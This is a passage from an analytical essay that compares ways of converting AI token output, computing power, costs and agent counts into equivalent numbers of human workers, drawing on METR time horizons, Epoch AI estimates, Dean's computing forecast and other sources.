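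The low value gives 300,000 people for GPT-4's chips, which by a coincidence of round numbers is exactly what Davidson got from tokens. Each GPT-4 token took about 10¹² operations, so a "person" producing 10 tokens a second used 10¹³ operations a second. Counting workers at 10 tokens a second therefore assumes that a computer can match a professional with a hundredth of the computing power that Carlsmith's central estimate gives for the brain. With GPT-5, at the 50 to 300 billion active parameters that Epoch AI estimates, the same person would need only 1 to 6 × 10¹² operations a second, which is below even the low value. Perhaps language models really do need that much less computation than brains for professional work, or perhaps 10 of their tokens achieve less than a person does in a second.

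People who cite Carlsmith's number tend to leave out his conditions. He assumed that the right software exists, and warned that it might be very hard to create. A computer would also need enough memory and the ability to move information quickly enough. OpenAI's chips could have had the raw computing power of 3,000 brains in 2023 without doing the work of 3,000 professionals, because the software they ran was GPT-4.

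Carlsmith was also estimating how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, and an AI worker might need far less, because the brain did not evolve to do a single job such as writing contracts. He says outright that his figure is not a unique "equivalent" of the brain, but a forecaster who divides a fleet's computing power by 10¹⁵ treats it as one.

### Is a machine's token worth a person's?

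Even if human speed were measured perfectly, the second assumption would remain, that a model's tokens and a person's do the same amount of work. This is hard to believe of models that reason before they answer. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a one-line answer. At human reading speed, that counts as 16 minutes of a professional's time. This overstates the model's contribution almost a hundredfold if the professional would have known the answer in ten seconds, and understates it by a factor of about 150 if the problem would have taken them a working week.

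A forecaster using a word rate would also count tokens that achieve nothing as human labour. These include tokens from the failed runs in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, which produced text before they hit the token limit. An AI company could therefore increase its estimated workforce by training its models to use more words for the same work.

For translation, the anchors err in the opposite direction and undercount the model's work. A model can translate a 1,000-word document by writing the new version once, in about 1,300 tokens if the result is in English. That output equals four minutes of work at reading speed or 19 minutes at typing speed. A human translator who reads the original, drafts, looks up terms and revises might need three hours. If the model's version is good enough to use, the typing anchor counts only about a tenth of those three hours, and the reading anchor less than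 a fortieth.

The size of a token can also change, because each company decides how its software divides text into tokens. If a new version made the average token one word long instead of three quarters of a word, the same text would contain a quarter fewer tokens. The company would then appear to lose a quarter of its workers unless the forecaster adjusted the conversion.

The capabilities-per-token term in the previous section's corrected formula is meant to account for these differences. It would have to be about 0.01 for the easy question, 150 for the hard one, and between 9 and 43 for the translation, depending on the anchor. A forecaster can't work out those values without knowing how long the person would have taken, and once they know that, they no longer need the word rate.

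### Why use them at all?

Forecasters keep using these anchors because the anchors require no data about tasks. To estimate how many workers a fleet could supply in 2030, a forecaster would ideally test the models of 2030 on real jobs, but those models don't exist yet. Human reading speed can be measured now and will be much the same in 2030. A forecaster can combine it with a projection of chips and a guess at the computation each token will require, and anyone who disagrees with the chosen rate can easily substitute another. When Carlsmith published his estimate in 2020, AI systems did so little professional work that there were almost no task times to measure.

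The anchors are more reliable for describing growth than size. If a company's output rises from 1 trillion tokens a day to 10 trillion, its human-equivalent workforce grows tenfold whether the conversion uses typing speed or reading speed, because the human rate cancels out. The comparison fails only if the value of a token changes, for instance if much of the increase comes from models writing longer chains of reasoning for the same questions.

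An error of a factor of ten in either direction is also tolerable for some purposes. Almost any of these rates is good enough to estimate whether the first AGIs could outnumber the few thousand people doing AI research, provided the cost of a token is not at the pessimistic extreme. Forecasters have much less reason to cite missing data as an excuse for the models already at work in late 2026, since they can give a person the same task and time them.

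## Economic anchors: task time, cost and the value of output

An economic anchor ties AI activity to something that employers and clients already measure, such as how long a job takes a person, what it costs, or what someone will pay for the result. Suppose a model uses 500,000 tokens, at a cost of $5, to do a job that takes an accountant an hour and that clients buy for $80. If its owner can produce 4 billion tokens a day, the model can do 8,000 of these jobs daily. A forecaster can convert them into accountants in three ways:

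| Anchor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | 4 billion tokens ÷ 4 million tokens for an eight-hour day's work | 1,000 accountants |
| Cost | $40,000 spent on AI ÷ $40 for an eight-hour day's work | 1,000 accountants |
| Value | $640,000 of finished work ÷ the $640 an accountant charges for a day | 1,000 accountants |

The answers agree here because every job succeeds and no price changes. With real models, some jobs fail and prices fall quickly, so the answer depends on which anchor is used.

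### Timing people and agents on the same tasks

The task times that Epoch AI and others use come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures them. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in those fields. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

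Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

**p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)**

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

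A forecaster can't convert a horizon directly into workers, because a horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Solving them all would replace 1,000 hours of human work without lengthening the agent's horizon. To count workers, the forecaster needs to know how long each task takes a human and how many tokens the agent used on it.

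Time horizons show which tasks the count can include, and they have lengthened quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long they would take a person.

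In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks, and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

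Any error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people carries over into the estimated number of workers. If a task takes a person half as long as METR thinks, an agent that completes it has replaced half as much work. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is much more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves.

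METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long experienced staff would take, because the people it hires start each task with little background. If employees work twice as fast as new contractors because they know the code, an agent that does the work of ten new contractors does the work of only five employees.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Difficulty therefore rises much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between 3 minutes and 30, although human time rises tenfold in both cases. A figure for tokens per human hour measured on short tasks may not hold for long ones.

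### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI used METR's task times and a psychological anchor to convert the same tokens into workers. Its estimate covers GPT-5 on OpenAI's hardware:

1. OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models processed 980 trillion in the whole of July 2025, so the figure is of a plausible size.
2. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.
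3. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by those figures gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.
4. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Comparing steps 2 and 3 gives a value for the capabilities-per-token term in the earlier formula. GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working day, so each of its tokens was worth 0.03 to 0.3 of a human token on these tasks. Epoch AI didn't want to rely on this ratio alone, because GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think.

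Task time still seems to account for most of the headline figure. The geometric midpoint of the range from 2.4 million to 24 million is about 7.5 million. Thinking speed probably explains the top of the interval. Even if OpenAI produced 100 trillion tokens a day and GPT-5 needed only 800,000 tokens for a day's work, the estimate based on task time would be no more than 125 million workers.

Epoch AI also compared its result with a count based on brain computing power, using Carlsmith's central value of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate a brain would perform 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in 24 hours. OpenAI's chips could perform about 10²⁵ a day, equivalent to 116,000 workers. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only about 60, or 70 with the rounded figure. The brain-based count also assumes a 24-hour working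 day, while Epoch AI's other count assumes eight hours. With an eight-hour day for both, the chips would match 347,000 people and the ratio would fall to 20.

Epoch AI arrived at 7 million AI workers by dividing a day's tokens from OpenAI's chips by the tokens in a day's work. Because the chips run seven days a week, each of these workers supplies 56 hours a week. Together they are equivalent to 9.8 million full-time workers on a 40-hour week.

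The estimate is based on a model and a set of chips from autumn 2025. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, and the company's token output and the work done per token have both changed.

### How many tokens make a working day?

The number of tokens that replace a day of human work is the weakest part of any such calculation. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx, uses Claude Opus 4.7 to build charts and financial models, and its published costs suggest about 7 to 30 million tokens for work that would take a junior analyst eight hours. On a set of AI research tasks, METR's agents averaged 29 million input tokens and about 500,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run, according to figures quoted by the blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*. Harder and less routine work might need around 100 million. Here is what the choice does to 19 trillion tokens a day:

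| Tokens for an eight-hour day | Basis | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Human thinking speed | 79 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 2.4 million |
| 30 million | SemiAnalysis's own work, high end | 633,000 |
| 100 million | Rough upper guess for harder work | 190,000 |

Part of this range comes from how people count tokens. At each step, an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier work, which all count as input tokens. SemiAnalysis uses about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90% of the input is text the model has already processed and stored. At that ratio, the model wrote only about 100,000 of every 30 million tokens, less than half of what a person thinks in eight hours at Epoch AI's speed.

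Epoch AI's 19 trillion is an estimate of the tokens OpenAI's models generate, but the 30 million it is divided by consists mostly of tokens an agent reread. The values in the last two rows of the table are therefore probably much too low. The division is valid only if both figures count the same kind of token.

### The cost of an hour's work

Measuring in money avoids this problem because providers already charge less for stored text than for new text. SemiAnalysis paid $7 to $30 for AI to do a day of analyst work, or about $1 to $4 per hour of human work. Epoch AI got a similar result for GPT-5. At $10 per million tokens, a METR task that takes an engineer an hour would cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer.

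Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) found a much wider range. Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. He took the costs from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the amount it could spend per task. On the same chart, human engineers cost about $120 an hour.

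At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (OpenAI's o3) for an hour of human work. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and would still fail half the time. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising as horizons lengthened, and that the longest tasks a model could do might not be worth giving it.

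Ord warned that METR had based its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models on an older model, o1, so the real costs might be several times lower. A bigger problem is that the chart plots spending limits, not what the models spent on typical tasks. A model's horizon lengthens partly because it solves a few very long tasks, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Ord's method then divides that limit by the horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks.

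In METR's run data, GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, around a hundredth of Ord's figure for two-hour tasks. An employer would also pay for failed attempts, but if half the attempts failed and cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per success would only double. A few dollars an hour is therefore a better estimate than $120 for counting workers, at least on tasks of this kind.

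Forecasters can also express the cost anchor in chip-hours. caseymilkweed estimated that about $6 of computing, roughly half the price of renting an H100 chip from Amazon for an hour, replaced an hour of expert work on METR's tasks. At half a chip-hour per hour of work, the 4 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had in use at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million experts at once. The world has about 1 billion knowledge workers, so caseymilkweed concluded that the chips could replace only about 1% of them, even if AI could do everything they do.

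This understates how much work the chips can do, because they can run around the clock. In full-time equivalents, 8 million becomes 34 million, or 3.4% of the knowledge workforce. The same method gives 4 million full-time equivalents for the 480,000 chips that OpenAI used to run models in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 9.8 million. The two estimates are close for calculations this rough, but they are not independent, because both use METR's task times.

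### If the first expert-level AI is expensive

All of these costs are for work that models can already do. The first AI to match top experts might cost far more, as Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Models can often produce better answers by using more computing power on each one, for instance by reasoning for longer. A company might therefore reach expert level for the first time only by spending heavily on every task. Greenblatt gave a rough example:

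1. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If that tripled every year for three years, it would reach $15 million an hour.
2. At $300 an hour for a top expert, the same money would hire 50,000 people.
3. If the AI cost ten times as much as the expert, the money would pay for only 5,000.
4. AI can run for about four hours for every hour that a person works, so the 5,000 amount to 20,000 human equivalents.

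Earlier forecasters, including Karnofsky and Davidson, expected tens or hundreds of millions. The result depends almost entirely on step 3. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. If it spent all of that on running agents, under Greenblatt's assumptions it would have the equivalent of about 6,000 top experts. If the AI cost 3% as much as the expert, which is roughly what models cost on tasks at their 50% time horizon, Anthropic would have the equivalent of 2 million.

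Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini, released roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and, he said, perhaps as capable overall. If the number of human equivalents grew 50-fold in a year, 20,000 would become a million. When a commenter asked how long the shortage would last, Greenblatt said three months or less was plausible. The commenter thought so short a delay would change little, but Greenblatt disagreed, because by the time expert-level AI became cheap, the money that had once paid for it might buy AI far better than any expert.

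### What clients would pay for

The value anchor counts only work that a client would accept, at the price the client would pay a person. Task time and cost don't show whether anyone would buy the result. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this anchor. Its projects are real jobs from freelance platforms such as Upwork and cover 23 sectors, from jewellery design to game development. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) gives the example of a window design with the wrong dimensions, which fails however good it looks because no client would pay for it.

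By mid-2026, the best score had risen only from 2.5% to 4.17%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, said at the time that she didn't expect a rapid jump. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 15.8%, nearly four times the previous best.

A pass rate of 15.8% is a share of projects, which may differ from the share of the money AI could earn. Suppose a platform has 90 projects at $100 each and ten at $5,000, and AI passes 16 of the $100 projects. It has completed 16% of the projects but only 2.7% of the work by value. The index also leaves out the value of AI's help on tasks it can't finish alone. Sehwag suggested that an agent might cut a 30-minute task to 10 minutes for someone who checks its work. That would save two thirds of the person's time, but the agent would score zero if it couldn't finish the task alone.

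OpenAI's GDPval test produces much higher numbers. Professionals compare the AI's work with that of a human expert in their own occupation, without knowing which is which. When Patwardhan and colleagues introduced the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in 71%.

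A score of 50% on GDPval is roughly what a second expert of the same ability would get, so it doesn't mean that half of the work is unusable. GDPval gives the model a clear brief and the files it needs, while many Remote Labor Index projects involve video, 3D models or other formats that language models handle badly. A forecaster who valued AI's work by GDPval would therefore count it as equivalent to many more workers than one who used the Remote Labor Index. GDPval is probably closer to office work and the Remote Labor Index to freelance design, and neither was built to represent the whole economy.

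Real purchases would be better evidence than either test. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in which one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. So some people accept AI's work in place of other people's, but the survey result doesn't give a price for that work.

A forecaster with sales figures would still have to choose which year's prices to use. If AI cuts the price of translating a page from $40 to $4, a company that translates the same number of pages earns a tenth as much. At the new price, it would appear to have lost 90% of its AI translators, although they are doing the same work. Economists avoid a similar problem by measuring growth in constant prices, and a forecaster could value AI's output at what people charged before AI entered the market.

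### The same budget a year later

Falling prices have the opposite effect on the cost anchor. In its September 2026 report *The plunging price of thought*, Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. After four quarters, the same performance costs 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, of the original price, so a fixed budget buys about 13 times as much of it.

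If an AI does an hour of human work for $10, a budget of $1 million buys 100,000 hours, about what 48 full-time employees work in a year. If the price falls as fast as it has on the benchmarks, the same budget a year later would buy the work of about 610 employees. A company that also quadrupled its budget, as Anthropic has been doing each year, would get the work of about 2,400.

The 13-fold figure applies to work at a fixed level of difficulty. Companies tend to use the savings to attempt harder tasks, for which they pay more. The rate at which prices fall also varies widely between tests, with other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

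Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent activity. Forecasters who scale their estimate of the AI workforce only by the number of chips will miss this gain, which doesn't include any improvement in what the agents achieve.

caseymilkweed used a slower price decline, tenfold a year, to project that the world's chips would be able to replace 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The arithmetic is sound, but cheaper tokens don't enable a model to do new kinds of work, so task coverage still limits how many people the chips can replace. An estimate of AI workers based on cost should therefore come with a date and the level of performance it assumes, just as economists state which year's dollars they are using.

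### Economic and psychological anchors compared

| | Psychological anchors | Economic anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One human rate and a token count | Human times, costs or prices for many tasks, and AI results on the same tasks |
| Reach to future systems | Any system whose tokens or computing power a forecaster can project | Existing systems, unless the forecaster also projects how well future ones will do |
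| Sensitivity to task choice | None, because every token counts the same | High |
| Stability over time | Human rates hardly change | Tokens and dollars per hour of work can change several-fold in a year |
| Closeness to economic value | Distant | Close for task time and cost, closest for value |

The psychological anchors look better on task choice than they are, because they give the same answer for every task by ignoring differences that can be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with the lengths of tasks that AI companies report from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows how wrong a forecaster could be after timing AI on one kind of work and applying the result to another. It doesn't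 show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because Naam was comparing tidy benchmark tasks with messy real ones.

The stability of human rates is also of limited use, because a count based on them does not change when a model's output becomes more valuable. Reading speed will be the same in 2030, but a model's tokens may be worth ten times as much by then. An economic anchor would reflect that increase, provided someone repeated the measurements.

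For today's models, the economic anchors are clearly better. Task time is usually the most practical of them because it doesn't depend on what a provider charges, and a forecaster can remeasure it whenever a new model comes out. For 2030, a forecaster has to guess either what a token will be worth or how many tokens an hour of work will need, which amounts to the same guess. Measured task times at least give that guess a known starting point and a trend. Using the unadjusted reading rate for 2030 also involves guessing that a model's token will be worth exactly as much as a person's. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's tokens were worth at most about a third as much as a person's.

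## Counts of deployed agents

A forecaster can count agents using only the number of chips and the number of agents each chip can run, without deciding how much human work a token replaces. But "agent" can mean a trained model, a product built on that model, a customer's account, a running session, or a helper that a session starts, so the same activity can produce very different counts.

### One job, 50 agents

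Suppose a company wants to check the finances of 50 suppliers, and an AI model needs six minutes for each one. The company can set up the job in several ways:

| Arrangement | Agents | Time to finish | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session checks all 50 suppliers | 1 | 5 hours | 5 |
| One session starts four helpers and splits the work equally | 5 | 1 hour | 5 |
| A script starts a separate session for each supplier | 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |

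The company uses one model, one product and one account in every case. The average number of agents running over the day is also the same, at about 0.2 (5 agent-hours ÷ 24 hours). An average over time is therefore much harder to inflate than the number of sessions started or the peak number of agents running. In practice, though, splitting a job adds some agent-hours, because each helper has to read the same instructions.

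Agents often divide their work by starting other agents. The sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* include branches where one agent started others. According to O'Reilly's *This Week in AI*, a single task can turn into dozens of calls to a model once agents search, use tools, check their work and start other agents.

*The Pando Problem* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, compares AI systems to Pando, a stand of aspen in Utah. Pando has about 47,000 trunks and a single root system, so it can be counted as one tree or thousands. An AI "individual" could likewise be a single conversation, the character that users meet in every conversation, or the trained model underneath. Kulveit wanted to understand how AI systems might behave if they don't see themselves as separate individuals. An economic forecaster doesn't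 need to know which is the true individual, provided every count uses the same unit.

The number of agents running on given hardware depends on whether a forecaster counts copies of a model or the sessions that share a copy. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, calculated that one large chip of the kind he expected in 2027 could hold a single copy of a model and serve 440 sessions from it at once, which could be counted as one agent or as 440.

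Sessions also differ in the share of time they spend working. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) notes that an interactive session spends most of its time waiting for the user's next command. It reserves the term "digital employee" for an agent that can take a rough request and work on it continuously, eight hours a day and five days a week.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

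In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Meta's Muse. If a session starts a helper that runs alongside it, the helper would presumably count as a second agent.

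The calculation starts with high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and holds the model and the text of each active session. This memory is in short supply, which limits how many AI chips can be made.

1. Li projected how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers would ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. He converted that into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300.
3. He multiplied the chips by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time.

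The chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. The range depends partly on the model, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

The difference between the models comes entirely from step 3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can run before responses become too slow, by replaying recorded coding sessions. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used a similar figure, 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million chips. Each chip would then run one to five agents on a top model.

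Li and Bye convert agents into workers by hours alone, so an agent that runs continuously counts as 4.2 full-time equivalents. Stewart gives the result as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, which implies an unrounded range of about 33 to 171 million agents. The 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro become 8 billion full-time equivalents. For comparison, Li and Bye put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at 100 million.

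This conversion ignores how fast the agents work, how good their work is, which tasks they can do and how much supervision they need, so it would give the same result for agents running a model from 2023. Measured in hours, the DeepSeek agents supply between 11 and 57 times as much labour as the agents on top models, but they supply no labour for tasks that only a top model can do. Li and Bye acknowledge that they compare only working hours, and that agents can work much faster than people, with varying quality.

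### Capacity is growing faster than computing power

The estimate also describes agent capacity, which may be far larger than the number of agents in use. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could keep chips from coming online. Epoch AI notes that its data on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, is based on chip shipments, and that some of those chips may never be installed, while older ones wear out or lose value.

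The headline range also assumes that every chip runs agents, although AI companies need chips for training and experiments too. If they all devoted 44% of their computing power to running models, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, the range would fall to about 15 to 75 million agents.

Even so, inference capacity is growing quickly. The growth reported in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* amounts to a doubling about every five and a half months, compared with about nine months for raw computing capacity. One likely reason for the difference is that running an agent depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the total bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain that Epoch AI built a separate index for inference because performance can improve by much more than raw computing speed suggests.

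After two years at these rates, agent capacity would have grown 21-fold and computing power less than sevenfold.

### Would anyone pay for them?

To check their estimate, Li and Bye calculated the revenue the agents would generate. They assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers, who would pay current API prices. AI companies would then earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

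Twenty percent of the estimated capacity is about 7 to 34 million agents. To produce the revenue Li and Bye calculate, each agent would have to earn between $9 and $90 an hour, around the clock, depending on which end of the revenue range is paired with which end of the agent range. The higher figure is close to the hourly cost of an engineer.

At current prices, $1 trillion in revenue would pay for only 4% to 8% of the computing power, or 1 to 13 million agents on top models. A forecaster who assumed 170 million agents were at work would then overestimate the number by a factor of at least 13.

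One reader objected that prices have been halving every quarter. If prices kept falling by the 47% per quarter that Epoch AI measured, the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would shrink to between $200 billion and $420 billion after a year. But prices fall much less for customers who keep moving to the best model, so current prices are a reasonable assumption for an estimate based on top models.

The revenue check can't show which way the gap will close. In May 2026, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, which suggests that customers might soon use more agents if there were enough chips to run them. Five months later, Li and Bye asked whether so many chips would lead to a glut of agents. There could be too few agents now and too many by the end of 2027, because companies order chips well before they know what customers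 will buy.

### Copies and speed in *AI 2027*

A count of agents becomes an estimate of workers once the forecaster adds how fast each agent works and for how long. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, gave their counts in this form. In their scenario, the leading AI company has 50,000 agents in September 2026, each thinking at 15 times human speed. If each also works five times as many hours as a person, the calculation is:

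**50,000 agents × 15 × 5 = 3.75 million workers**

Using the factor of 4.2 for hours gives 3.15 million workers. By October 2027, the company has 330,000 agents running at 57 times human speed, equivalent to 94 million human workers with the factor of five. Over those 13 months, the number of agents grows less than sevenfold, while the equivalent number of human workers grows 25-fold.

The speed multiples again depend on an estimate of how fast humans think or read. Dean, who wrote the scenario's computing forecast, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second, the generous rate that Davidson used. Compared with the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, 500 words a second is 126 times human speed. If the scenario's speed multiple of 15 assumes the same human rate as Dean's, using reading speed instead would raise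 the count from 3.75 million workers to 9.5 million without any change in the agents.

A company can also choose between more agents and faster ones. To produce each token, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, along with the text of the session. Many sessions can share one reading of the model, which saves time overall, but each session then has to wait for the others. Dean worked out two extremes for 1,000 of the chips he expected in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters:

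| | Many slow agents | Few fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips holding each copy of the model | 1 | 10 |
| Sessions sharing each copy | 440 | 10 |
| Agents on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens a second for each agent | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens a second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The first arrangement has 440 times as many agents and produces about 15 times as much text. A company might still choose the second if it needed an answer quickly and each step depended on the last. The number of agents a chip can run is therefore meaningful only for a given minimum speed, so Artificial Analysis includes one in its test.

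Dean expected the leading company to choose a point between the extremes, running 300,000 agents at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. The number of agents doubles and their total token output grows 3.7-fold. Neither figure reflects the improvement in the scenario's AI over the same period, from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence.

Multiplying the number of agents by their speed can also overstate what they achieve. An agent that thinks 57 times as fast as a person still has to wait for an experiment to finish. Dean allocates only 6% of the company's computing power to running AI researchers, because with a larger share the company would have more researchers than it could supply with computing power for experiments. He expects those experiments to take up 35% by late 2027. Because the agents would have to share this limited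 computing power, making them ten times as fast might speed up AI research by much less than ten times.

### What a count is good for

The best argument for counting agents is that other people can check the result. Two forecasters with the same data on chips, the same model and the same minimum speed should get similar numbers, whatever they think of the quality of the agents' work. If a forecaster is wrong about chip production, shipment data will eventually show it. It is much harder to settle a disagreement about how many professionals 100 million agents could replace.

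Some forecasts also depend on the agents themselves and little on what they achieve. Energy is the clearest case, because an electricity company can use figures for agents' power use without knowing how good their work is. The main result of Artificial Analysis' test is the number of agents per megawatt. Wccftech gives 61,400 for the GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would use about 31 gigawatts. The same chips running top models would use roughly the same power for 33 to 171 million agents, or between 180 and 940 watts per agent. For scale, Dean expected the world's AI data centres to need 62 gigawatts in 2027.

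The comparison between chips still depends on whether agents are counted per megawatt or per chip. Nvidia, which makes the GB300, advertises up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chip. The figures Wccftech reports imply 24 times as many per megawatt and 41 times as many per chip. A buyer would care more about the ratio for whichever resource, electricity or chips, is in short supply.

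Counts are also useful for planning supervision. If one person can watch 20 agents at a time, 33 to 171 million agents would need 1.7 to 8.6 million supervisors on duty at every moment. Covering all 168 hours of the week with staff who each work 40 hours would take 4.2 times as many people, or roughly 7 to 36 million. Very slow agents would need as many supervisors as fast ones, unless slower work was easier to watch.

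Internet traffic is a less certain example. O'Reilly reports that agents now generate most web traffic, based on data from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Website owners need to know this to plan their servers. But one agent comparing prices can visit hundreds of pages while another spends all day editing a single file, so the number of agents is a poor predictor of the number of visits.

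### Counting the agents in use

Figures for agents in use are much harder to find than figures for capacity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most careful public list, counts products. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30: 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents, and 13 platforms for automating office work. Another list they consulted has more than 600 entries.

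To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings through tools and adapt to new tasks. In practice, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own. Staufer and colleagues left out agents that companies use only internally and agents that specialise in one field, such as coding-only assistants. They also merged some products from the same company into a single entry.

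These rules are sensible for studying safety practices, which was the purpose of the Index. As evidence that a product was important enough to include, Staufer and colleagues used search volume, stars on the software site GitHub, and the value or standing of the company behind it. But even a count of products depends heavily on the definition. Nearly all of the 30 products rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the same market can be counted as 600 agents, 30 or three. None of these counts measures how many sessions are running.

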